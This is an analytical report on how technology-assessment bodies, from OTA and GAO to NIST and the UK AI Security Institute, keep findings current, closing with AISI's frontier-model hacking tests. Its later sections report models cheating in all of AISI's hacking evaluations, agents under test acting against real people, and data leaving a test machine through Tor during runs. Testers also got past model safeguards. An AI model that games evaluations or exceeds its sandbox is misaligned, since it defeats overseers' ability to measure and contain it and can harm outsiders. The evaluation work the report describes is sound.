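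In January 2019, after Congress asked for a more prominent office, GAO announced a new Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team. It began with 49 staff and planned to grow to 70 within the year and eventually to as many as 140. *Bring back the OTA* (Duffany, 2025) quotes GAO as saying it had published close to 40 technology assessments since 2019. That is about six a year, up from roughly one a year before. GAO also introduced two-page explainers called Spotlights, which take much less time than full assessments, and in November 2024 it issued the first of a planned annual series on emerging technologies. GAO's assessments normally offer policy options and leave the choice to Congress, as OTA's usually did.

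Some people still doubt that an auditor suits this work. Michael McCord, who served on a panel that reviewed Congress's scientific advice in 2019, told a House hearing that GAO is designed to look backward. GAO faced a more immediate danger in 2025, when a House bill proposed cutting its whole budget by 49%. Gene Dodaro, the head of GAO, warned that he would have to stop all technical assistance to Congress and reduce spending on science and technology. The final law, passed that November, kept GAO's funding about level. Belonging to a large agency protects a small unit from being singled out, but exposes it to any attack on the agency. The proposed cut had little to do with GAO's technology team, which would have suffered anyway.

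### How their AI reports have aged

GAO published its first assessment of AI in March 2018, almost nine months after the expert forum it drew on. The assessment covered cybersecurity, automated vehicles, criminal justice and financial services. OpenAI released its first GPT language model that June. The report's policy questions, such as how to encourage organisations to share data and whether regulation needs updating, are still worth asking, but its description of what AI can do is now only of historical interest.

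GAO's second assessment, in December 2019, covered machine learning in drug development. GAO reissued it with revisions six weeks later, so it can correct a published assessment when it wants to, but nothing required it to update the assessment when the science changed. In November 2020, less than a year after the original report, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods. This made a problem that had held up drug researchers for decades much easier.

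POST published an explainer on AI in December 2023 and a briefing on its policy implications in January 2024. Both came out before September 2024, when OpenAI released the first of its models trained to reason at length before answering, so a reader who relied on them today would miss one of the main reasons models have improved since. The explainer's account of basic terms should last fairly well, because most of what a new MP needs to know about training data or bias has not changed.

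In September 2025, GAO published a two-page Spotlight on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. That is enough space to explain what an agent is and what might go wrong. But a Spotlight is a poor place to record how well agents perform, because any performance figure from that month is now obsolete. ARC-AGI-3 scores changed greatly in much less time.

Shorter papers can be published sooner, but their length does little to keep the findings current after publication. They are also cheaper to replace, but someone has to decide to replace them, and none of these offices seems to have had a fixed rule for when to do so.

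### Trying to bring back OTA

Congress never repealed the law that created OTA, so it could reopen the office simply by funding it. Rush Holt, a Democratic congressman and physicist, introduced bills in 2001 and 2003 that would have authorised $20 million a year, but neither got out of committee. Supporters later asked for much less. In 2016 the House voted 223 to 179 against an amendment to provide $2.5 million, and similar amendments failed in 2011, 2014, 2017 and 2018.

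Supporters of reviving OTA came closest in 2019, when the House passed a spending bill with $6 million for the office. Mark Takano, a California Democrat, and Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, also introduced bills that addressed many of the old complaints. According to the Congressional Research Service, a renamed office would have accepted requests from any member, reported preliminary findings and given informal briefings without waiting for its board's approval. But the final spending law contained nothing for OTA and instead gave GAO an extra $40 million, part of it for scientific staff.

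GAO's new team was one reason the attempt to revive OTA failed, because members who wanted better advice could vote for it without creating an agency. The National Academy of Public Administration, a non-profit that Congress had commissioned to study the question, recommended strengthening GAO and the Congressional Research Service and did not evaluate reopening OTA. McCord, who was on its panel, explained that Congress had chosen not to revive OTA for 25 years and might not sustain it if it did. This was probably a fair reading of Congress, but by this reasoning each failed attempt to revive OTA counts as evidence against the next one.

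Old grievances about OTA also persisted. At a House hearing in December 2019, 24 years after OTA closed, Bill Posey, a Florida Republican, brought up the Heritage Foundation's 1984 report on OTA and missile defence. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and physicist, replied that reading OTA's work could have saved taxpayers $25 billion.

Support has since shrunk and become more partisan. Duffany reports that the House bill had 51 co-sponsors in 2019, one of them a Republican. Later versions had 31 and then 11, all Democrats. In May 2025, 34 House Democrats again asked for $6 million, but the law funding Congress for 2026 did not include it. Tillis's staff had said he would not sponsor another bill.

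Closing an office does not automatically send its work elsewhere. Congress's other substitute for OTA was the National Academies, which OTA's opponents had recommended. Requests to the Academies rose from about 22 per two-year Congress to 59 in 1997 and 1998, but were back to their old level by 2001. The Academies' studies took 18 months on average, and agreeing a contract before the work could start often took another six to nine months.

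### Features that go with survival

The table compares the eight bodies on five features that might explain why some lasted. The entries are judgements. They describe each body when its future was in question, or in its usual state if it has lasted.

| Body | Outcome | Short products | Regular users | Cross-party control | Host | Avoids recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTA | Closed 1995 | Few | Committee leaders | Yes | None | Mostly |
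| Danish Board | Lost state grant 2012 | Some | Fewer each year | No | None | Sometimes |
| Flemish institute | Closed 2012 | Some | Growing | Yes | Parliament, for premises and services | Often |
| AHCPR | Cut 1996 | Few | Few in Congress | No | Health department | No |
| POST | Lasted | Yes | Any member | Yes | Parliament | Yes |
| TAB | Lasted | Few | Most committees | Yes | Research institute | Usually |
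| Rathenau Institute | Lasted | Some | Parliament, government and public | No | National academy | No |
| GAO's team | Grew from 2019 | Yes, since 2019 | Many committees | No | GAO | Usually |

Regular users look like the best protection. All four survivors had them, while OTA, the Danish Board and the Walloon council each lacked them in some way. The Flemish institute doesn't fit this pattern, because requests were increasing when parliament closed it. Perhaps its users welcomed short answers on cyberbullying but could easily have got them elsewhere.

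The next factor in survival is a host organisation. All four surviving bodies belong to a larger organisation that employs their staff or handles their administration, and that would notice if they closed. However, a host did not save AHCPR's guidelines, and the Flemish parliament closed the unit it hosted. A host seems to help most when it has its own reasons to keep the unit. Karlsruhe, for example, wants to keep its contract, and it has more than 100 other researchers in the same field for TAB to draw on.

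Cross-party control explains less about which bodies survived than its reputation suggests. OTA and the Flemish institute both had cross-party boards and closed, while GAO's team has no such board and grew. In Germany, the rule that every party must agree to each study seems to have worked because it gives each party some reason to defend the results, which a seat on the board alone does not.

The evidence on whether making recommendations endangers an assessment body is mixed. AHCPR's experience clearly shows the risk of telling a well-organised profession what to do. But the Rathenau Institute regularly makes recommendations and has lasted, and the Flemish institute's reluctance to take positions did not help it. TAB lasted for decades without relying on short products. A body that assesses AI needs to work quickly to be accurate, but these cases give little reason to think that speed will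 keep it open.

Eight bodies are too few to establish which features helped them survive. If four of the eight had a feature unrelated to survival, the chance that those four would be exactly the survivors is 1 in 70. With five such independent features, the chance that at least one would fit perfectly is about 7%, before allowing for the judgement involved in filling in the table with the outcomes already known. The survivors also differ in ways the table leaves out. All four serve national legislatures, whereas the Flemish institute served a regional one. POST and TAB were also cheap enough that closing them would have saved almost nothing, although the Danish Board was cheap too and every party in the Folketing agreed to withdraw its funding.

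## Which public assessments are already updated continuously?

Parliamentary technology offices rarely had a fixed rule for replacing an old report, but some other public bodies have followed one for years. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) republishes its face recognition results whenever it finishes testing a new algorithm. Medical reviewers search for new trials every month or so, and government statisticians revise their estimates of economic growth on dates they announce in advance. NIST also runs a database of software flaws, but it has fallen badly behind.

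### Face recognition tests

Until 2017, NIST tested face recognition in rounds every few years. SecureIDNews' *NIST launches ongoing face recognition test to evaluate accuracy* (2017) reported that, starting that February, developers could submit software at any time, and NIST would test it in order of arrival and post each result when it was ready.

Almost any organisation can enter, and *FATE* (Hanaoka, 2025) lists the tests as free and open worldwide. *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) sets out the conditions. An entrant must sign an agreement, write from its own email domain and have a real website. It sends NIST finished software, which NIST runs without knowing how it works. Staff first check that the software gives the same outputs as it did on the developer's machine, then time it, run the full evaluation and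 publish the results. The software may not contact any server. If it tries, NIST stops all of that organisation's tests and deletes its reports.

Developers had to wait 120 days between submissions when the programme opened, according to ID Tech Wire. NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016) now sets the wait at four calendar months, which allows about three entries a year on each of the main tests. The limit saves computing and also makes it harder to tune software to the test. A developer who could submit every day could try small changes, keep whichever ones raised the score, and gradually fit the software to the test photographs, even though NIST keeps them private and supplies none for training.

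Each time an algorithm finishes a test, NIST regenerates the report with all developers' results, so entries from last year appear beside entries from this week. NIST labels a developer's two latest algorithms "new" and runs them on every active test. When the developer submits another, NIST relabels the older of the two "old", archives its results, and may not run it on later sets of photographs. Grother and colleagues acknowledged that an old algorithm could outperform its successors and still be missing from the main results page. This rule would be a bigger problem for an AI assessor, because people keep using old models, and nobody can recall an open-weight one.

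The reports have dates and release notes, so someone comparing two editions can distinguish improvements in the software from changes to the test. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2021) includes a March 2020 note that NIST had removed some images that should never have been in the test, such as tattoos of faces and photographs hanging on the wall behind the person. Every algorithm's miss rate fell, although none of the software had changed. In December 2020 NIST added two sets of harder photographs, dropped algorithms from before June 2018 from its charts, and suspended one kind of search because it used too much computing.

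Submission was continuous, but reports were infrequent at first, with almost nine months between those two editions. They then became more frequent. The February 2021 edition was the fourth, and Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* counted the February 2023 edition as the twenty-first update. The service still stops occasionally. NIST suspended testing for about a month in 2025 to update its computers, according to Biometric Update's *Daon, Pixel in image quality pole positions as paused NIST biometric tests*.

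The old rounds of testing were too far apart to keep up with changes in the software. NIST found that 5% of searches failed to return the right person in 2010, 4% in 2014 and 0.2% in 2018. The twentyfold drop after 2014 came as developers adopted convolutional neural networks, a type of machine learning suited to images. By 2018 about 25 developers had surpassed the best algorithm of 2014, and an agency that had bought its system based on the 2014 report would have had little warning. By February 2023 the best algorithm failed in 0.12% of searches.

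Having a permanent collection of algorithms also let NIST study new questions quickly. For a report in December 2019, NIST ran nearly 200 of them on more than 18 million images to measure how errors differed between demographic groups. Recruiting the developers for a separate study would probably have taken months.

Miss rates on portrait photographs were near 0.1%, close to saturation, so NIST added harder pictures, including some from airport kiosks, on which even the better algorithms often missed more than 20%. It also published results across a range of operating conditions. A face recognition system gives each possible match a similarity score and can ignore any score below a threshold. The 0.1% figure, for a gallery of 12 million people, was measured with the threshold at zero, where the system always offers its best candidate and leaves a person to check. An airport with nobody to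 check would need a higher threshold. When Grother and colleagues allowed a false match in only one in a thousand searches for people outside the gallery, the two best algorithms missed between 3% and 5% of the people who were in it, and the other leading ones missed more than 8%. An AI assessor could similarly plot a model's score against the computing budget or the number of attempts.

But face recognition is easier to assess than general-purpose AI. The question of whether two photographs show the same person will mean the same thing in ten years, so NIST can add photographs without changing what it tests. NIST also receives finished software, with no prompts to improve or tools to add. A frontier model, by contrast, may gain an ability that nobody has written a test for, and its scores on existing tests depend on elicitation, such as the prompts and tools that testers give it.

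Keeping the test data secret is harder too. NIST runs face recognition software on its own machines, but AI companies usually keep their best models on theirs, so the tester has to send them the questions as soon as testing starts. A contract can forbid the company to store or study the questions, but the tester then has to trust the company or find a way to check that it complies.

### Living reviews in medicine

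A systematic review uses a stated method to gather all the studies of a medical question and weigh them together. Shojania and colleagues (2007) followed 100 of these reviews in *How Quickly Do Systematic Reviews Go Out of Date?* Half went at least five and a half years before new evidence made an update necessary, but 23% needed one within two years, and 7% already needed one when they were published.

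Elliott and colleagues (2014) proposed the living systematic review in response. Reviewers keep searching after publication and add new evidence as it appears. Because this is expensive, Elliott and colleagues (2017) later set three conditions for starting a living review: the question matters for a current decision, the existing evidence leaves real uncertainty, and research that could change the answer is likely to appear. A team can retire the review when any of these conditions no longer holds.

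The three conditions would work fairly well for deciding which AI findings need continuous updates. AISI's statement that models struggled to design a plasmid meets all three. Its explanation of why open-weight models are hard to protect doesn't meet the third, or barely meets it, so AISI could leave it for an ordinary update.

Researchers who maintain a living review search for new studies themselves, often monthly, rather than taking submissions. Under guidance from Cochrane, an international network that produces such reviews, a team that finds nothing new can report only the date of the search. It can wait to add a small study that would not affect the conclusions, and it publishes a new version when the evidence warrants one. Readers can therefore see both when the team last searched and when the conclusions last changed. Few government reports on AI give the date of the last search.

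In May 2020, Cochrane's living review of convalescent plasma (blood plasma from recovered patients) as a treatment for COVID-19 included eight studies with 32 patients in total and could draw no firm conclusion. A year later it included randomised trials covering more than 12,000 patients, and concluded with high certainty that plasma did not reduce deaths among people with moderate or severe illness. For those patients, this removed most of the uncertainty that had justified frequent updates.

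The World Health Organization (WHO) turned such evidence into a living guideline, which began with steroids in September 2020. In January 2022 it conditionally recommended sotrovimab, an antibody drug, for people with mild illness who were likely to end up in hospital. That September it strongly recommended against the drug. WHO reversed its advice because the virus had changed, not because the original trial was wrong. Laboratory work suggested that the drug would no longer stop the Omicron variant. WHO sensibly did not wait for a new trial to confirm this, since a trial might have taken longer than the variant lasted. AI assessors must also decide whether to wait for direct evidence when a dangerous ability spreads to open-weight models before anyone has measured the harm.

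The work needed to keep a review current varies enormously. Millard and colleagues (2019), in *Feasibility and acceptability of living systematic reviews*, studied six pilot reviews and interviewed 27 people who worked on them. Teams screened between three and 300 references a month, which took from five minutes to 32 hours. The interviewees were enthusiastic, but they stressed that a living review needs a motivated and well-organised team, and they complained about slow publication. There is less evidence on fatigue. People who volunteer for a pilot are likely to be keen, and their mood in its first year or two is weak evidence of how they would feel in the fifth.

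Living reviews also work poorly for AI because the models keep changing. A 2020 trial of a steroid is still evidence about that steroid, so each new trial narrows the uncertainty. A test of last year's model is much weaker evidence about this year's, and an average of the two results would not describe either model accurately. Living reviews suit questions that outlast individual models, such as whether a particular kind of safeguard tends to work.

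### One quarter of economic growth

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis estimates gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the economy produces, on a fixed schedule. It publishes a first estimate about a month after each quarter ends and updates it in each of the next two months. It also revises the figures every year and overhauls them more deeply about every five years. Inconvenient figures are hard to delay because the release dates are known in advance.

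BEA publishes its first estimate before all the data are available, so it fills the gaps with assumptions, particularly about trade and unsold goods in the quarter's last month. Later revisions can be large, as they were for the final quarter of 2008, during the financial crisis.

| Published | Estimate | Annual rate | Fall in the quarter itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2009 | First | −3.8% | 1.0% |
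| February 2009 | Second | −6.2% | 1.6% |
| March 2009 | Third | −6.3% | 1.6% |
| July 2009 | Five-yearly overhaul | −5.4% | 1.4% |
| July 2010 | Annual revision | −6.8% | 1.7% |
| July 2011 | Annual revision | −8.9% | 2.3% |

BEA quotes growth as an annual rate, the change that would result if the quarter's pace lasted a year. If *g* is the annual rate, the change within the quarter is (1 + *g*)^(1/4) − 1. For the first estimate that is 0.962^(1/4) − 1, a fall of about 1%. The February revision came mostly from data showing that exports and stocks of unsold goods were lower than BEA had assumed. Later revisions drew on fuller annual surveys and other records. The July 2009 overhaul made the fall look milder, so the estimate did not move steadily towards its later value. Revisions after 2011 have kept the annualized fall above 8%.

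President Obama signed a stimulus law of about $787 billion on 17 February 2009, ten days before the second estimate, so Congress had debated it using a figure that showed less than half of the fall. Congress could not sensibly have waited until 2011, and waiting a month would have helped only somewhat. BEA handles this problem by publishing early figures and also publishing how wrong they tend to be. Historically, the first estimate has moved up or down by about half a percentage point by the second estimate, and by more than a point by the latest one. Old estimates stay in public archives, so a historian can reconstruct what officials knew on a given day.

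An AI assessor could use almost the same method for elicitation. The economy's output in late 2008 was a fixed amount that statisticians measured more accurately over time. Likewise, GPT-5.6 Sol was the same model before and after OpenAI changed the two settings that raised its ARC-AGI-3 score. An assessor could issue a first estimate soon after a model's release and a second after a few more weeks of work on prompts and tools. After doing this for several models, it could publish the usual gap between the two estimates.

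GDP revisions can go up or down, but better elicitation can only raise the best performance that testers have found. A first estimate of what a model can do will therefore usually be too low, and an assessor should say so rather than give an equal error margin on both sides. Statisticians also know roughly when the missing surveys will arrive, whereas nobody knows when someone will write a better harness. A new model needs its own estimate, just as a new quarter does, however well earlier estimates are revised.

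### A database that fell behind

When someone finds a security flaw in software, an authorised organisation gives it an identifier called a CVE number. Staff at NIST's National Vulnerability Database then "enrich" the entry by adding details such as a severity score and a list of affected products. Companies and agencies use these details to decide what to fix first. Every new CVE creates work for the database's staff, and NIST has no equivalent of its four-month rule to slow their arrival.

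Enrichment almost stopped in early 2024. NIST blamed the growing number of flaws and a change in support from other agencies. It hired a contractor and expected to clear the backlog by the end of September, but in November it admitted this had been too optimistic. VPN Central's *NIST shifts NVD to a risk-based model as CVE volume keeps climbing* reported that the backlog remained in April 2026. Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, told a conference that month that "our ability to keep up is just not there", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities*.

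NIST then stopped trying to analyse every CVE and began choosing them by risk. The Hacker News (2026) listed the new rules. Staff moved all backlog entries from before 1 March 2026 to a category called "Not Scheduled", except those in the government's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. They reanalyse an altered entry only if the change materially affects their earlier analysis. They also no longer routinely add their own severity score when the organisation that issued the CVE has supplied one. MeriTalk reported that users can ask NIST to analyse a particular entry, and that NIST will handle requests as resources allow.

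The "Not Scheduled" label is a good idea because it lets users know that nobody at NIST has analysed the flaw. They might take an empty field to mean that the flaw is harmless or that a score is coming. An AI assessor needs an equivalent label for models it has not tested. The change to severity scores is more worrying. It saves a lot of labour, but many of the organisations that issue CVEs are software companies scoring flaws in their own products. An overloaded AI tester would be under similar pressure to accept developers' own results, which would defeat its main purpose.

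The work has kept growing. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported on 18 November that the year's total had passed that mark, more than 300 a day. The total for all of 2024 was about 40,000. In August NIST asked the public how to modernise the database for an era in which AI helps find flaws (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*). Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek replied in *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI* that AI-driven threats were outpacing the usual ways of managing vulnerabilities, and proposed four structural changes to the whole CVE system. Legal priority has not cleared the backlog either. When US government funding lapsed in 2025, NIST stopped updating most of its website but exempted the vulnerability database, and the backlog remained.

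The workload of an AI assessor could grow even faster, because each test is run on every model at every level of elicitation effort. Covering 20 models with 50 tests at three levels of effort takes 3,000 runs. Each extra model adds 150 runs and each extra test adds 60, not counting old runs that are repeated with a better harness. The face recognition team limits its workload by running new tests on only two algorithms per developer. The vulnerability database had no such rule until its backlog was two years old. An AI assessor would do better to decide what to leave out before it starts.

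### NIST's AI Technology Evaluation

NIST has begun to evaluate AI the way it evaluates face recognition. Its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) started in July 2026 under the agency's Technology Test and Evaluation Division. It is separate from CAISSI, the government's centre at NIST for testing frontier models. In the first three tests, a model must interpret measurements from quantum dots (tiny devices that trap single electrons), check whether software has read part of a human genome correctly, and spot emergencies in video frames.

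The road map that NIST (2026) published at the launch borrows a lot from the face tests. NIST keeps the data sealed, accepts models from anyone who agrees to the rules, and tests them in order of arrival. It promises a leaderboard that gives each model's name, its scores and their uncertainty. The road map and each test have their own version number and change log. NIST's *AITE Overview* adds that NIST will update its summary reports at least once a year and make the tests harder as models improve.

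A laboratory or public agency can now bring NIST a task and its own unpublished data, and NIST will measure leading models on them. This may help with the shortage of good tests, because NIST gets a test that no developer has seen. The data's owner also learns which model suits the task without having to run an evaluation.

AITE also has gaps. The road map sets no minimum wait between submissions, so a developer might be able to tune a model to the sealed data by trial and error. It also doesn't specify what will happen to the results of superseded models. NIST hopes eventually to have hundreds of tests, but it gives no dates and will test models only "as capacity allows". The agency has reason to be careful about such promises, because its vulnerability database fell behind.

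The programme was still tiny in August, when NIST's *AITE Test Results* listed only one entry, an open-source model from autumn 2025 that NIST calls "Example Model 1". Its score on the quantum dot test shows how much may depend on elicitation. For each of 641 images, the model gives the probabilities that there is no dot, one dot or two. NIST squares the difference between each probability and the correct value, then averages the squares across all the images, so a lower score is better. Example Model 1 scored 0.27, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 0.30.

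The model would have scored better than that by giving each state a probability of one third for every image. Its error on an image with a clear answer would then have been ((2/3)² + (1/3)² + (1/3)²)/3, or about 0.22, and less on an ambiguous one. But the model may still have picked the right state more often than chance. A model that gave one state a probability of 100% and was right 60% of the time would also score about 0.27 on images with clear answers. Its problem would be overconfidence, which a different prompt might quickly reduce.

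The test can't distinguish between these explanations because the NIST (2026) specification allows one image and a fixed prompt. The fixed prompt makes the test easy to repeat, but it has the same drawback as ARC Prize's standard harness. AITE could add a second column for results with better prompts and tools, but the extra work for every model would slow the queue.

The choice of tasks also limits AITE. It measures narrow, useful skills with known right answers, and none of the first three tasks concerns hacking, biological weapons or a model acting on its own. NIST's *FAQs* warn readers not to expect similar performance on new data and tasks, but suggest that it may become possible to generalise somewhat once there are many more tests. NIST's face recognition tests never needed to generalise to other tasks, because they measured what users wanted to buy.

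## How does the UK AI Security Institute keep up with new models?

AISI tests for the dangerous abilities that NIST's new programme leaves out, and it has become faster at doing so. In 2026 it twice published results from hacking tests about a week after a company announced a new model. It has more trouble keeping its general conclusions current. Its broadest assessment, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, is almost a year old, and later tests have made several of its figures out of date. Two events also interrupted AISI's work in 2026. In July, agents under test acted against real people, and AISI suspended its riskiest work. In September, the White House asked American companies to withhold their new models from AISI.

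### A start-up inside a ministry

AISI is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so it works for ministers, whereas POST works for Parliament. The UK government founded AISI in November 2023 and, in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, gave it the job of making sure that progress in AI did not catch the UK or the world off guard.

The ministry employed only one AI researcher when the institute's chair arrived in June 2023. By May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical researchers (AISI, 2024), and it now has over 100 technical staff, including former senior people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. That is in the same range as OTA and well above TAB. Bloomberg has described the institute as the world's best-funded government-backed AI body, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan,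 2026).

AISI attributes its hiring to a "unique structure within the government" that lets it operate like a start-up. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that it still pays less than private companies. However, it can offer applicants plenty of computing power and priority access to the best models. If AISI lost access for a long time, it could therefore lose some of its staff as well as its results.

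No law requires companies to let AISI test anything. According to *Our 2025 year in review*, by AISI's then director (Beaumont, 2025), the UK government has signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere that include commitments to work with AISI, and AISI has a research partnership with Google DeepMind. Microsoft joined in May 2026. Companies that take part learn about weaknesses in their safeguards. When AISI's staff attacked the biological safeguards of OpenAI and Anthropic models, they found dozens, including new ways to get past the safeguards on almost any request. AISI gets more access than ordinary customers, because companies let it switch off the filters that block hacking requests.

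AISI cannot test every model, so in its first year it concentrated on those likely to match or beat the best existing ones, as it explained in October 2024. It also saves work by reusing Inspect, software it released as open source in April 2024. Inspect handles the routine parts of an evaluation: sending prompts, giving the model tools, carrying on long exchanges and having another model grade the answers. Testers can therefore run existing tests on a new model without rewriting this software. Several other national institutes use Inspect, including the American one, which should make it easier for governments to repeat each other's tests.

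A newer tool, optstop, determines how many attempts a model needs. It keeps running tasks whose results are still uncertain and stops once an estimate is precise or stable enough.

### What AISI keeps private and what it publishes

Developers see AISI's private results first, so they can fix a weakness before release. AISI also briefs national security officials and runs exercises with them on what future models might do. It publishes blog posts on particular models or questions. The Trends Report, its broadest publication, combined two years of tests on more than 30 models.

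AISI's post on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, published on 30 April 2026, is typical of its reports on single models. On the hardest set of hacking tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time on average, compared with 68.6% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, Digital Today reported. GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes and 22 seconds to work out how one program functioned, which might take a human expert about 12 hours. It also became the second model to complete a simulated attack on a company network, although the network had no active defences, as The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* noted.

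Unlike the Trends Report, such a post names the model, so a reader in December can look for a newer one.

But AISI has published few posts of this kind. By the end of 2025 it had tested more than 30 models, but its blog listed only three posts on named models: one on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one on OpenAI's o1, and one on whether three Claude models would misbehave. For most of the others, outsiders have to rely on anonymous points in a chart. Some results also stayed private for a long time, such as the 2025 measurements of open-weight models described below.

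AISI has been more open about the faults in its methods. In July 2026 it reported that it had found models cheating in all of its hacking evaluations, which is a good reason to treat individual scores with some caution.

### How long a result takes

Outsiders can measure the time from a model's release to AISI's publication, but usually not the production lag, which is the time from the last test to publication, because AISI doesn't reliably give test dates. Its July 2026 comparison of open and closed models, for instance, includes none.

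| Model | Release | AISI's result | Publication | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Announced 7 April 2026 | Hacking tests | The following week | About a week |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | Hacking tests, with the US centre | About 23 July | About a week |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | Comparison with closed models | Between 7 and 21 July | One to seven weeks |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Zero Energy network | 1 December 2026 | Two to three months |

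The April dates come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* and Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. AISI was also this quick with o1, which OpenAI released on 5 December 2024. AISI and its American counterpart published their joint tests of it on 18 December.

The timing of the Kimi K3 test was especially useful because the results came out a few days before the model was due to become available for download. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that made the model, first offered it as a service and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The UK and US governments reported that it trailed the leading American models at hacking.

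The short delays all involve tests that AISI already had. The Zero Energy result for GPT-6 Astra took longer, probably partly because that network was new and partly because AISI had paused its riskiest tests when the model came out. So the table shows how fast AISI can run an existing test, but not how fast it can produce one that is hard for the newest models.

### Later results that overtook earlier ones

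AISI revised the Trends Report's eight-month doubling time after about two months. In February 2026 it estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate the length grows almost sixfold in a year, compared with 2.8 times at the old rate. AISI's post with the new figure came out in May. By then Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had gone well beyond the new trend, and AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of faster growth.

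Some of this revision may come from a change in the measure. The Trends Report followed progress from early 2023, whereas the February estimate starts with the arrival of reasoning models. The February estimate also requires a model to succeed 80% of the time instead of 50%, but that probably matters less, since AISI had found a doubling time of eight months at both levels in November 2025. AISI also limited each model to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. In another post that summer, it reported that raising such limits changes how fast the frontier appears to move. A doubling time therefore needs to be reported with its token limit, much as an ARC-AGI-3 score needs to be reported with its harness.

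Models can also change while keeping the same name. AISI's simulated company network, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The first version of Claude Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts and a later version in six of ten, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. If the two versions were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide in more than a third of such comparisons. The later version's success in three of ten attempts on an industrial control network, which no model had solved before, is better evidence that it had improved.

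#### Open-weight models

AISI's figures for how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier show how unpublished results can make the public record misleading. The Trends Report gave a lag of four to eight months, based on other organisations' data. AISI's internal hacking tests on open models from 2025 had found a lag of six to ten months, but AISI did not publish that range until July 2026, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The same post gave a new lag of four to seven months. A reader comparing the Trends Report's figure with the new one would see almost no change, while AISI's own measurements show that the lag had narrowed by two or three months.

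AISI measures how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding the closed model that an open one matches and counting the months between their releases. GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, did about as well on short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. On The Last Ones, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, which is a longer lag of nearly seven months. AISI now has 96 short tasks but used only the 70 that allowed a comparison with older results. This is a sensible precaution, but it gives less detail about performance on the hardest tasks, because only eight of the 70 are at expert level.

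The true lag may be a little shorter, because AISI made no special effort to elicit the open models' full capabilities. A full-length run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek did not get as far as even the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5. Defenders would most like to know whether open models will repeat the jumps made by Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, but AISI warned that its result does not predict this.

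#### Zero Energy

After a model completed The Last Ones in April, AISI began building harder networks with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on computer security. The hardest is Zero Energy. It has stronger security controls, and its designers did not plant a way in. GPT-5.6 Sol, which AISI was already testing in July, never solved it. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every run they completed, using routes they found themselves, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

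Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and that its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. A model that succeeds 78% of the time has only about a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row, so Astra's true success rate on this network is probably at least 78%.

On a real network it could be much lower. AISI had turned off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. All three models in the comparison also come from OpenAI, so the result is weak evidence of how other companies' models would do. AISI expects to test some of those models later.

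The NCSC responded the same day with Peter Haigh's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Haigh called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability" and urged organisations to expose less of their systems to the internet, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The NCSC also warned that any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date, according to fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network*. None of the advice was new, but the NCSC wanted organisations to act on it faster.

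This is about the best example so far of a government test result reaching the people who need it. The NCSC had helped design the test, so it could publish advice at once, and it told readers which of their own documents to replace. AISI has done less for its own readers. The Trends Report dates from December 2025, so the NCSC's warning covers its hacking chapter. Yet AISI's website still advertised the report at the top of the page announcing the Zero Energy result, and the linked report gives AISI's estimate of the doubling time as roughly eight months. A one-line note with the date and a link to the May post would fix that.

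### The July incident and the pause

AISI's hacking tests gave models generous conditions, including access to the open internet, because a human attacker would have it. In late July 2026 AISI was comparing an old simulated network with a new one in 122 runs with seven models. On the morning of 28 July its security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Within about an hour they had stopped every run and isolated the machines.

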